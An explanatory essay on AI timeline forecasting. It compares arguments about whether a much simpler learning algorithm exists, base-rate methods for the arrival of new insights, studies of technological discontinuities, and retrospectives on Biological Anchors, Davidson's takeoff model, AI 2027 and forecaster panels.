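The brain's recipe fits in 750 megabytes, but even a short description can be extremely hard to find, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with every added bit. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, testing one design per lifetime.

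Evolution searched blindly, however, while researchers can reason about why a design failed, test parts separately and study a working example, the brain. Byrnes expects studying the brain to help a lot. He thinks that once people understand the outline of its algorithm, they would quickly fill in the details from some 100,000 neuroscience papers. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that neuroscience is an old field and its researchers still haven't found a core algorithm, if there is one. This is a good reason to doubt that they will find it soon, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is complicated.

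Another common objection is that if such a valuable method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs like this are rare, but he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize that had gone unproved for well over a century when he wrote. He argues that the difficulty of finding a proof doesn't mean the proof must be long.

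### Culture and accumulated content

In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a capable mind is mostly content, meaning a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He thought the architecture that holds them together mattered much less. If he is right, a better learning algorithm could not by itself replace the slow work of building up that content.

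Human history offers some support. No one person invented farming, mathematics and rocketry, and a child who grew up alone would invent none of them. People acquire these skills through language, schooling and tools, so some of what looks like the power of the brain's algorithm comes from the surrounding culture.

Recent AI development also fits Hanson's view fairly well. In the experiment by Patel and Han, six years of improvements in data helped more than six years of improvements in model recipes. Patel describes companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, including specialists in tidying Word documents. He also thinks the importance of data explains why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, since competitors can copy data through a model's answers more easily than they can copy training tricks. Rogers (2026), in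 *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, raises a related question about Sutton's lesson. On one reading, the lesson is that methods that use computation beat methods that use human knowledge, but language models get their abilities from text full of human knowledge.

Byrnes answers with the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody had taught them a grammatical language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not invent grammar. He also points out that a person who moves into industrial design just learns it, without anyone having to redesign their brain.

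These examples show that the brain can create some content as well as absorb it. But the children invented one language together, which is far less than all of science. Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea that a small program could quickly become expert in everything by itself. It is weaker against a more efficient learner, because existing content is easy to copy. A new method could be trained on the same books and code as today's models. If it learned as much from them with a hundredth of the compute, that would be a large improvement even if most of its ability still came from content.

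### Have known methods captured most of the gain?

The optimiser is probably the best example of a component near its limit. Researchers have proposed many replacements for Adam, but developers still use it widely after more than a decade, and newer optimisers such as Muon bring real but limited improvements. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. But according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the biologically plausible alternatives researchers have tried don't match it on large models. Byrnes's own estimate that changes to the core algorithm since the Transformer have brought less than a 10× improvement also suggests that the current design has little room left to improve.

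This evidence concerns changes close to methods that already work, and shrinking gains within one family of methods are a poor guide to what another family could do. The Transformer turned out to have a better scaling exponent than LSTMs, even though someone who had refined only LSTMs could easily have concluded in 2016 that sequence learning was near its limit. Shrinking gains do suggest that a much better method would have to differ in something basic, such as how it stores memories or chooses what to learn next.

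### What would settle it?

Some future results would distinguish the two views better than arguments about the brain can.

| What to watch | Result that favours a much simpler successor | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language from about 200 million words | A model reaches adult ability with modest compute | It gets there only with far more compute per word |
| Byrnes's driving comparison | A general learner drives well on cheap hardware | It needs a data centre, or many specialised parts |
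| Research on the cortex | A simulation of one circuit learns to see, speak and move | Different regions turn out to need different learning rules |
| New architectures in small experiments | One improves faster with compute than the Transformer, and keeps doing so at larger sizes | Many serious alternatives all have about the same slope |

A language model that passed Byrnes's company test would refute his claim that such models can't become generally intelligent. A simpler method could still exist, because one method working well doesn't rule out a more efficient one. If language models stalled, that would leave room for a successor but wouldn't show that the successor would be simple.

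With enough text and compute, a fairly short procedure for training language models produces a wide range of abilities that nobody programmed separately. This makes Minsky's view that intelligence needs hundreds of different mechanisms harder to defend, at least for machines. Byrnes also expected that training on problems with checkable answers would not be enough. Models trained this way have since taken on much longer software tasks, so a low limit on what the method can do is now less likely, although those tasks are still much easier to check than how well a company is run.

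This success is weak evidence about the most efficient way to learn. Developers had a huge supply of text and usually found it cheaper to add more than to learn more from each page, even though training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. They have also had little reason to look for other methods. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that companies won't risk a new approach while larger models keep improving, and that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives already available. He expects a successor to start roughly where language models stop and to improve at a similar rate. Byrnes instead expects it to look unimpressive beside language models until shortly before it overtakes them, in which case benchmark scores would give very little warning.

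## How can the chance and timing of a new insight be estimated?

Forecasters can estimate the chance and timing of a new insight by counting how often comparable insights have arrived and assuming that the future will resemble the past in some respect. Deciding what to count is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Arguments about the brain may persuade someone that a simpler method exists, but they don't show when it will be found, and benchmark trends may not either.

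### How many insights are still missing?

In 2018 a research group called the Median Group published a model that treats general AI as a project with some number of missing ideas. The group listed major technical insights from the history of AI. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. The category is broad, and according to *More Insight Timelines*, the list goes back to China's Han Dynasty, around two thousand years ago.

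Epoch AI explains the model in a review of AI forecasts. The group selected discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their cumulative number since 1945. The model's user then guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found.

A simplified version shows what this guess does. Suppose people found n insights in T years at a steady rate, and that these are a fraction f of the total. The total is then n/f, and finding the rest will take

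T × (1 − f)/f years.

With T = 73, for the years from 1945 to 2018, the remaining wait is 8 years if f is 90%, 73 years if f is 50%, and 657 years if f is 10%. The number of insights on the list cancels out, so changing which discoveries are included doesn't change the forecast, provided that the count still rises in a straight line.

Someone who doesn't want to commit to one value of f can use a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total number of insights is many times the number found. In the simplified version, the chance that the total is more than x times the number found is x^(−α), and the chance of finding everything within h years is 1 − (T/(T + h))^α. If α is small, most of the insights probably haven't been found yet.

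| Belief in 2018 about the share already found | All found by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group model, as Epoch AI reports it | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Simplified version, α = 0.22 | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Simplified version, every share equally likely (α = 1) | 14% | 30% | 53% |

An α of 0.22 nearly reproduces the published figures. It implies a 50% chance that people had found less than about 4% of the necessary insights by 2018. Few AI researchers would offer that estimate unprompted. Someone who considered every share from 0% to 100% equally likely would get probabilities more than three times as high from the same history.

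Epoch AI also questions the straight-line model, because progress could slow if people have already found the easy insights, or speed up as more researchers join. Eight of its staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each one. They gave the straight-line model 3% on average, and half of them gave it 1% or less.

The model estimates when people will have every insight that general AI needs. A single new insight could simplify learning methods and change the pace of progress long before then, and the model doesn't estimate the chance or timing of such an insight.

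### Learning from a run of failures

A second approach needs only a record of how long people have tried without success. It starts with a problem that the mathematician Laplace posed. Someone who knows nothing about astronomy has seen the sun rise on each of the past N days. What is the chance that it will rise tomorrow?

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the sun has risen on all N days observed, the probability that it rises the next day is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

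Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted 64 failed years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The chance of failure is then 65/66 in the next year, 66/67 in the year after that, and so on. Multiplying these gives a 65/81, or about 80%, chance of failure in all of the next 16 years, which leaves about a 20% chance of success by 2036.

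Davidson thinks this estimate is much too high because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone applying it in 1956 would have been 91% confident of success within ten years.

He therefore chooses the first-year chance from comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and one imaginary success, the chance of success in the next year after N failed years is 1/(300 + N), and the chance by 2036 falls to 4%. He calls the results "semi-informative" priors because they use some knowledge of other technologies but no detailed view of how AI research is going.

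The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule. If serious work began only in 2000, there were 20 failures instead of several dozen, and the chance of success by 2036 rises from 20% to 43%. The start date matters much less with Davidson's lower first-year chances, because a few dozen failures are unsurprising when success was unlikely to begin with. For a first-year chance of 1/100, the later start raises the result from 9% to 12%.

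The choice of what counts as one attempt makes a bigger difference. Davidson also defines an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems.

| Unit for counting attempts | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

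The probabilities by 2036 are higher for researchers and compute because Davidson expected both to grow unusually fast, which would mean more attempts in the same period. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. To reach it, he combined the three units using weights he set by intuition and included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless because research has no clear first attempt whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson answers that the method doesn't depend on believing in literal attempts. It amounts to a probability distribution over how much time, labour or compute the goal will take, and one can judge that distribution directly. This resolves the objection about attempts, but the distribution still comes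 mostly from judgement.

Davidson finds that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against success soon, and that anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have started with a very low estimate. This conclusion carries over well to learning methods. Nothing has displaced neural networks for over a decade, which should lower the estimated chance of a successor but can't bring it close to zero.

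People have also given direct forecasts. According to Epoch AI's summary of a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 738 machine-learning researchers put the chance of advanced AI at about 12% by 2030, 40% by 2050 and 74% by 2100. Davidson's method gives 6%, 11% and 20% for the same years. Epoch AI thinks such low figures mostly reflect the possibility that several unforeseen breakthroughs are necessary. The surveyed researchers may have expected to need fewer breakthroughs or to make them faster, but a survey about dates can't show which. The survey also predates GPT-4, and only 17% of those invited took part.

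### Counting past changes in learning methods

Davidson's question concerns something that has never happened. Large changes in learning methods have happened, so we can use their number to estimate how often they occur. One standard calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that large changes arrive at random, at an unknown average rate of μ a year. The chance of none in the next h years is then e^(−μh).
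2. Before looking at the record, weight each possible rate in proportion to μ^(−1/2). This is the Jeffreys prior. It leads to the same answer whether one describes the pace as changes per year or as years per change.
3. Update on the record. After k changes in T years, the weights are proportional to μ^(k − 1/2) × e^(−μT).
4. Average e^(−μh) over those weights, which gives (T/(T + h))^(k + 0.5).

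The chance of at least one large change in the next h years is therefore

1 − (T/(T + h))^(k + 0.5).

If the past period is the 11 years from late 2015 to late 2026 and the forecast covers the next five, T/(T + h) is 11/16, or 0.6875. If there were no changes in the past period, the chance of none in the next five years is the square root of 0.6875, about 0.83, so the chance of at least one is about 17%.

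| What counts as a large change | k | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that replaces neural networks as the leading approach | 0 | 17% | 28% |
| A new architecture that most leading models adopt (the Transformer) | 1 | 43% | 62% |
| The same, or a major new way of training (reinforcement learning on checkable answers) | 2 | 61% | 80% |
| The same, or a widely used improvement such as the Chinchilla balance, mixture-of-experts models or rotary position encoding | 5 | 87% | 97% |

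Every row uses the same history, so two people who agree on every fact about the past decade could give 17% and 87% because they have different kinds of change in mind. A forecast of "a new paradigm within five years" means very little without a list of past events that would have counted as one.

A simplification that replaced much of today's machinery would probably fall between the first two rows. But those rows cover changes of any kind, and many successful changes do not make a method simpler. MuZero, for example, had a longer description than AlphaZero. Judging by the count alone, a large simplification should therefore be less likely than a large change of any kind.

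Even with a fixed definition, one event is too few to establish a rate. For k = 1, the middle 90% of the distribution for μ runs from one change every 62 years to one every 2.8 years. The chance of a change within five years is 8% at the slow end and 83% at the fast end. The 43% is an average over the whole distribution.

A prior that gives every rate the same weight would instead produce 31%, 53% and 68% for zero, one and two past changes. The choice of prior matters most when there is the least evidence, as with the rarest and most important changes.

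A convenient starting point can also easily skew the result. Suppose AlexNet and the Transformer both count as large changes. If the 14-year record starts just before AlexNet's success in late 2012, k is 2 and the five-year chance is 53%, but if it starts just after, k is 1 and the chance is 37%. People naturally start histories of deep learning with AlexNet because it made the period interesting, so the count is probably biased upwards.

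### Large jumps in other technologies

Machine learning has had few such events, so one option is to use evidence from other fields. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 case studies, including bridge spans, explosives, book production and superconductors.

The researchers extended each earlier trend and calculated how many years early each new result arrived. Suppose a record of 600 normally rose by two a year, but reached 800 after five years. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the result came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend or might only reflect how messy that trend was.

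Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. Twelve, or 32%, had a large jump that was also a clear break. Ten events produced these clear, large jumps, including the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by the same measure.

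AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. A separate investigation, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those would pass a stricter test, as its writer supposed in a reply to a critic, the share falls to 8%.

Many of the trends cover centuries, so the 32% is not a chance per decade. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an average of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 0.5% over five years. The 17% from counting changes in learning methods is much higher, but it uses a very different definition.

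At 3× a year, a hundred years of ordinary software progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. No new method could do that, since even the largest training runs use far fewer operations. At the same rate, Byrnes's predicted 1,000-fold saving would equal only 6.3 years of progress, and the Transformer's estimated 1,300-fold advantage over the LSTM about 6.5 years, both too little to count even as a moderate jump.

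The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied illustrate this. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of earlier results on ImageNet, although the comparison uses only two earlier years of results. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. Neither finding rules out important new ideas, because even a very large change can be hard to distinguish from the trend in a field that already improves several-fold a year.

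Jumps and insights also don't always occur together. The Great Eastern, an 1850s steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship was a good idea. Penicillin was a major discovery, yet AI Impacts found no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis. Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps more often than steady work on known methods does.

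Jumps were also more common in trends that followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each and the other 22 averaged 0.7, counting moderate and unclear jumps. The compute needed for a broad capability seems closer to overall performance than to a single feature, so it may be less prone to jumps than the whole sample suggests.

The study is more useful as evidence about what follows a jump. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year around and after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. For example, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about 40 years.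 Still, the pattern gives some reason to think that a new method could speed up later progress as well as bring an immediate gain. The Transformer's record alone doesn't suggest such a speed-up.

### What a count leaves out

Every list of insights depends on hindsight. Some ideas, such as multi-query attention, look minor until models grow, so the most recent years of any record probably contain changes that nobody has recognised yet. If recognition takes about three years, only the first eight of the past 11 years can be counted fully. One known change in eight years implies a 52% chance of another in the next five, compared with 43% if all 11 years are counted. Somebody may also have published the next large idea already, in which case the remaining wait is for others to notice it.

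A list of the ideas that led to today's methods also leaves out those that looked just as promising but led nowhere. Such a list can help estimate how often large changes happen, but not how likely a particular new proposal is to lead to one.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently, but one discovery can lead to several others. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin until a surprising material was found in 1986. Within two years, related discoveries had raised the record temperature to around 125 kelvin. A forecast based on the jumps before 1986 would have predicted little progress, while one made in 1988 that counted each new material as a separate breakthrough would have predicted far too much. If large changes in learning methods also come in clusters, two past changes may provide little more information than one.

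The number of researchers has also changed. If, for illustration, it has grown by 20% a year since 2015 and continues to, the next five years would contain about 1.7 times as many researcher-years as the past 11. Counting in researcher-years instead of calendar years would raise the chance of another change from 43% to 78%.

That correction is probably too large because later ideas are usually harder to find. Davidson's percentage increases allow for this, since each further attempt takes more research than the one before. When research effort grows steadily, these percentage increases come at a steady pace, and the estimate returns to roughly 43%. Choosing between 43% and 78% therefore depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is unknown and also makes the returns to research so uncertain. AI agents make the estimate harder still, because nobody knows how many researcher-years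 their work is worth.

Some ideas also arrive long before anyone has enough compute to use them, as self-play in Go and the LSTM did. When such ideas succeed depends more on how fast compute grows than on how fast new ideas are discovered. If one large change came in the past 11 years and compute now grows half as fast, in doublings per year, the next five years will bring only as much compute growth as two and a half of the earlier years did. The chance of another large change in those five years then falls from 43% to 26%.

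These delays sometimes make a change easier to predict. Grace points out that aeroplanes were faster than most ships while their range was still far too short to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range both improved gradually, but the record for the fastest crossing jumped in 1919, once they could fly far enough. Somebody who had tracked aircraft separately could have predicted the jump.

A learning method with a better scaling exponent could behave the same way. Suppose a new method needs ten times as much compute as a Transformer at 10^20 FLOP, but this disadvantage halves with every tenfold increase in scale. The two methods would be equally efficient at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the new method's developers started at 10^20 FLOP and used ten times more compute every two years, they would reach that scale in a little under seven years. Unlike a count of past insights, small experiments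 could give a rough date for a particular candidate, because they can measure both the starting disadvantage and how fast it shrinks.

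## How wrong have earlier forecasts been?

Another way to forecast advanced AI is to extend the trends in compute and software progress until they reach an estimate of what such a system needs. Several forecasts of this kind are now old enough to check. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called "Biological Anchors" or "Bio Anchors". Cotra expected much slower software progress than most later studies have found, which is the main reason her dates were too late.

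### Biological Anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked when someone could train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first guessed how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She based her guesses on biological "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in the brains of all animals during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of the probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected effective compute by multiplying the expected growth in spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency. For each anchor, this gave the date when effective compute would reach the requirement. Weighting the anchors by their probabilities gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031,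 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had focused on the framework's structure and that many of its input numbers were rough.

### Where the error came from

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander revisits Cotra's forecast, using John Crox's comparison of it with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra forecast software progress of about 1.3× a year, while the later figure is 3×. She forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, compared with 10.7× in the later data. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close, although she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

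GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's median requirement was about 10^35, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of 10^12. In a simplified calculation where it grows by a constant factor G each year, that takes 12 / log₁₀ G years.

| Rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Later figure for compute only | 4.7× | 18 |
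| Later figure for software only | 8.3× | 13 |
| Later figures for both | 10.7× | 12 |

The full report was more elaborate, and its median was later than 2042. But the table supports Alexander's view that correcting the estimate of software progress alone would have removed most of the error.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which estimated progress at about 1.7× a year. She also had a colleague's summary of Grace's older study, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months (1.9× to 1.3× a year).

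She then chose a rate at the slow end of this evidence because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could test improvements on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both reasons were sensible, and she said that others might adjust the figure in the opposite direction. On a log scale, her adjustment explains less than a third of the gap between 1.3× and 3×, and most of that gap was already present in the AlexNet result.

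Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already found the simple improvements, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. This is plausible, but the effect of task difficulty is hard to separate from other differences between image classifiers and language models. Cotra might have done better with a result from the same period for machine translation, which had improved by about 4× a year. The large models she was thinking of had much more in common with a translation system than with AlexNet. One translation result would also have been weak evidence, but using both results would at least have shown that the rate could differ a lot between tasks.

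The corrected 3× is also disputed. It comes from language models between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the arrival of the Transformer. Cotra's requirement assumed the methods of 2020, when GPT-3 already used a Transformer, so some of the measured gain came before her forecast began. But studies that count post-training mostly give rates well above 3×. The later data show fairly clearly that 1.3× was too low, but not what the right number was.

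### Davidson's model and its recalculation

Tom Davidson published a successor to Biological Anchors in 2023, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do part of the work of AI research speed up progress in both software and chips. One input sets how far plentiful AI labour can make up for things that stay scarce, such as chips and time for long training runs. In the model, spending grows at its existing rate until a "wake-up" date, when investors realise how valuable AI could be, and then grows much faster.

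As Alexander explained in an earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten, the model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, each with a range of possible values. The computer picks a value for every input, simulates the resulting future, and repeats this many times. The median date for human-level AI was 2043. Davidson expected the step from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them to take about three years. (Readers can try their own inputs in the online version that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.)

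Alexander reports that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's figures moved the date from 2043 to 2030. This makes the error look simpler than it was, because faster growth rates account for only about half of the change. On their own, they moved the interactive model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from cutting the compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That cut rested on a guess, much less certain than the growth rates, that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

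In the earlier essay, Alexander also worried that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps unintentionally, until the answer matches what people around them already believe. The date of 2043 closely matched expectations in early 2023. He now says that 2030 matches expectations in 2026, which is a reason to be careful, because if expectations influenced the choice of inputs, their agreement with the model is not independent evidence for either.

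### One wrong number or a wrong method?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's structure was sound. AI did improve mainly through larger training runs and more efficient use of compute, and with better values for two inputs, her 2020 forecast would have roughly matched the one many people hold today.

A critic who replied to the review thinks the method itself was at fault because people can't get good estimates by averaging guesses about something they don't understand. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a modest amount. For example, five factors each wrong by 2×, in random directions, typically give an answer wrong by less than 5×. But rough estimates fail if one guess has no connection to the question. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, where over 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose brains seem to have little to do with how hard it is to build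 human-level AI.

Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that can plan over hours to days, barely changes the forecast. The critic replies that this misses the point, because whoever accepted the nematodes also chose the anchors that look sensible.

The critic is right that nobody has confirmed any of the anchors. An AI system might need 10^30 FLOP or 10^38, and we can't tell which from events since 2020. But the error we can identify is in a rate that researchers could measure and later did. The case is therefore poor evidence that modelling is hopeless, and also poor evidence that the anchors were good, since the model's final answer hasn't been tested. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the median of 2052 is wrong only compared with what forecasters expect now.

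In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method more modestly, as a useful way to set rough limits on when AI might arrive, though he agreed with most criticisms of its details. By that standard, the early end of the forecast matters most, and it was only a 10% chance of AI by 2031. If AI arrives around 2030, as many forecasters now expect, the report will have failed, or nearly failed, as a bound too.

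### Did a new paradigm arrive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Biological Anchors at the time, in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He expected somebody to find a different approach to AI that would make the compute calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would probably find something better first. He therefore expected AI earlier than Cotra did, whether or not deep learning worked quickly.

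Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines but that the new paradigm hasn't appeared. He sees one relevant break in the trend since 2020. Around 2024, the length of tasks AI systems could do began to grow faster, as developers trained models to reason at length before answering. He considers this change too small to count.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had been about a hundred times apart. Reasoning at the time of use made up much of the difference, and Cotra's calculation left it out because it counted only training compute. The critic considers this exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter disagreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than paying a person. If so, reasoning gives a boost worth a year or two of progress rather than a new trend.

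The disagreement is partly about how large a change has to be before it counts as a paradigm, and Yudkowsky hadn't said. Training R1-Zero to reason greatly improved its mathematics, but DeepSeek started from a base model that had already taken a lot of compute to train. So reasoning changed what a given amount of training compute could achieve, but training compute still mattered. That seems closer to large, unexpected software progress than to the replacement Yudkowsky described. It still supports his complaint that a smooth trend leaves no room for surprises of this size.

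### Grading *AI 2027*

Other forecasts have been too fast. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI could automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, the scenario would therefore be wrong, but that wouldn't make their overall forecast a bad one.

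In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that, overall, events had moved at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or a little later if growth in compute slows.

The average covers a wide spread:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025. The scenario had 85%.
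- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- A valuation of $500 billion came in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's time horizon at 80% reliability moved at 1.04 times the pace of the writers' actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained a mistake.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 0.65 figure is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them concerned compute, which the writers thought was too much weight for one topic.

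The AI Futures Project estimated that AI's speed-up of research was also behind its forecast, for a different reason. It explained in a comment that it had set the starting level for early 2025 too high, before METR's experiment showed that AI tools could slow programmers down. By late 2025, the speed-up was about what the project had assumed for early 2025. Starting from the wrong level can make a forecast's date wrong even when the estimate of the trend is good.

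That verdict soon changed too. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November he thought an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". The main new evidence was a METR report that found AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check this. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these updates but thought some people had started to treat superintelligence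 in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

In the same month, Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Both sides could be right about their own measure, since *AI 2027* looks roughly on schedule when judged by clean, checkable software tasks, but well behind when judged by ordinary work inside an AI company.

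*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admits that the scenario's main measure, the time horizon, is weak because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The forecasts now also extrapolate revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. These measures are closer to the predicted outcome, though the speed-up in particular is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

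### Panels of forecasters

Experts and skilled amateurs have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and climate change and some of them "superforecasters", who have strong records on other questions. The results for the first 38 questions are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

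| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are less independent than they look, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of language models in 2022 would have made all of them. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. A rule such as "assume progress will be faster than the experts say" would therefore have failed there.

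Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no clear evidence that it beat the trend. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no relation to forecasters' views about long-term risks, so we can't use it to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

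Forecasts in a later survey were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting advanced AI soon. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and much too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion.

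Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone, including himself, had underestimated the pace of progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected progress too soon, usually by less than a year. *2025 in AI predictions* lists worse errors in that direction, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and one person's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

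The panels and *AI 2027* forecast AI progress as a whole, which includes bigger training runs, more spending and better products. A forecaster could be right about learning methods and still underestimate MATH scores because compute grew faster than expected. Of the errors here, only Cotra's directly involves the rate of software progress.

### Ranges that were too narrow

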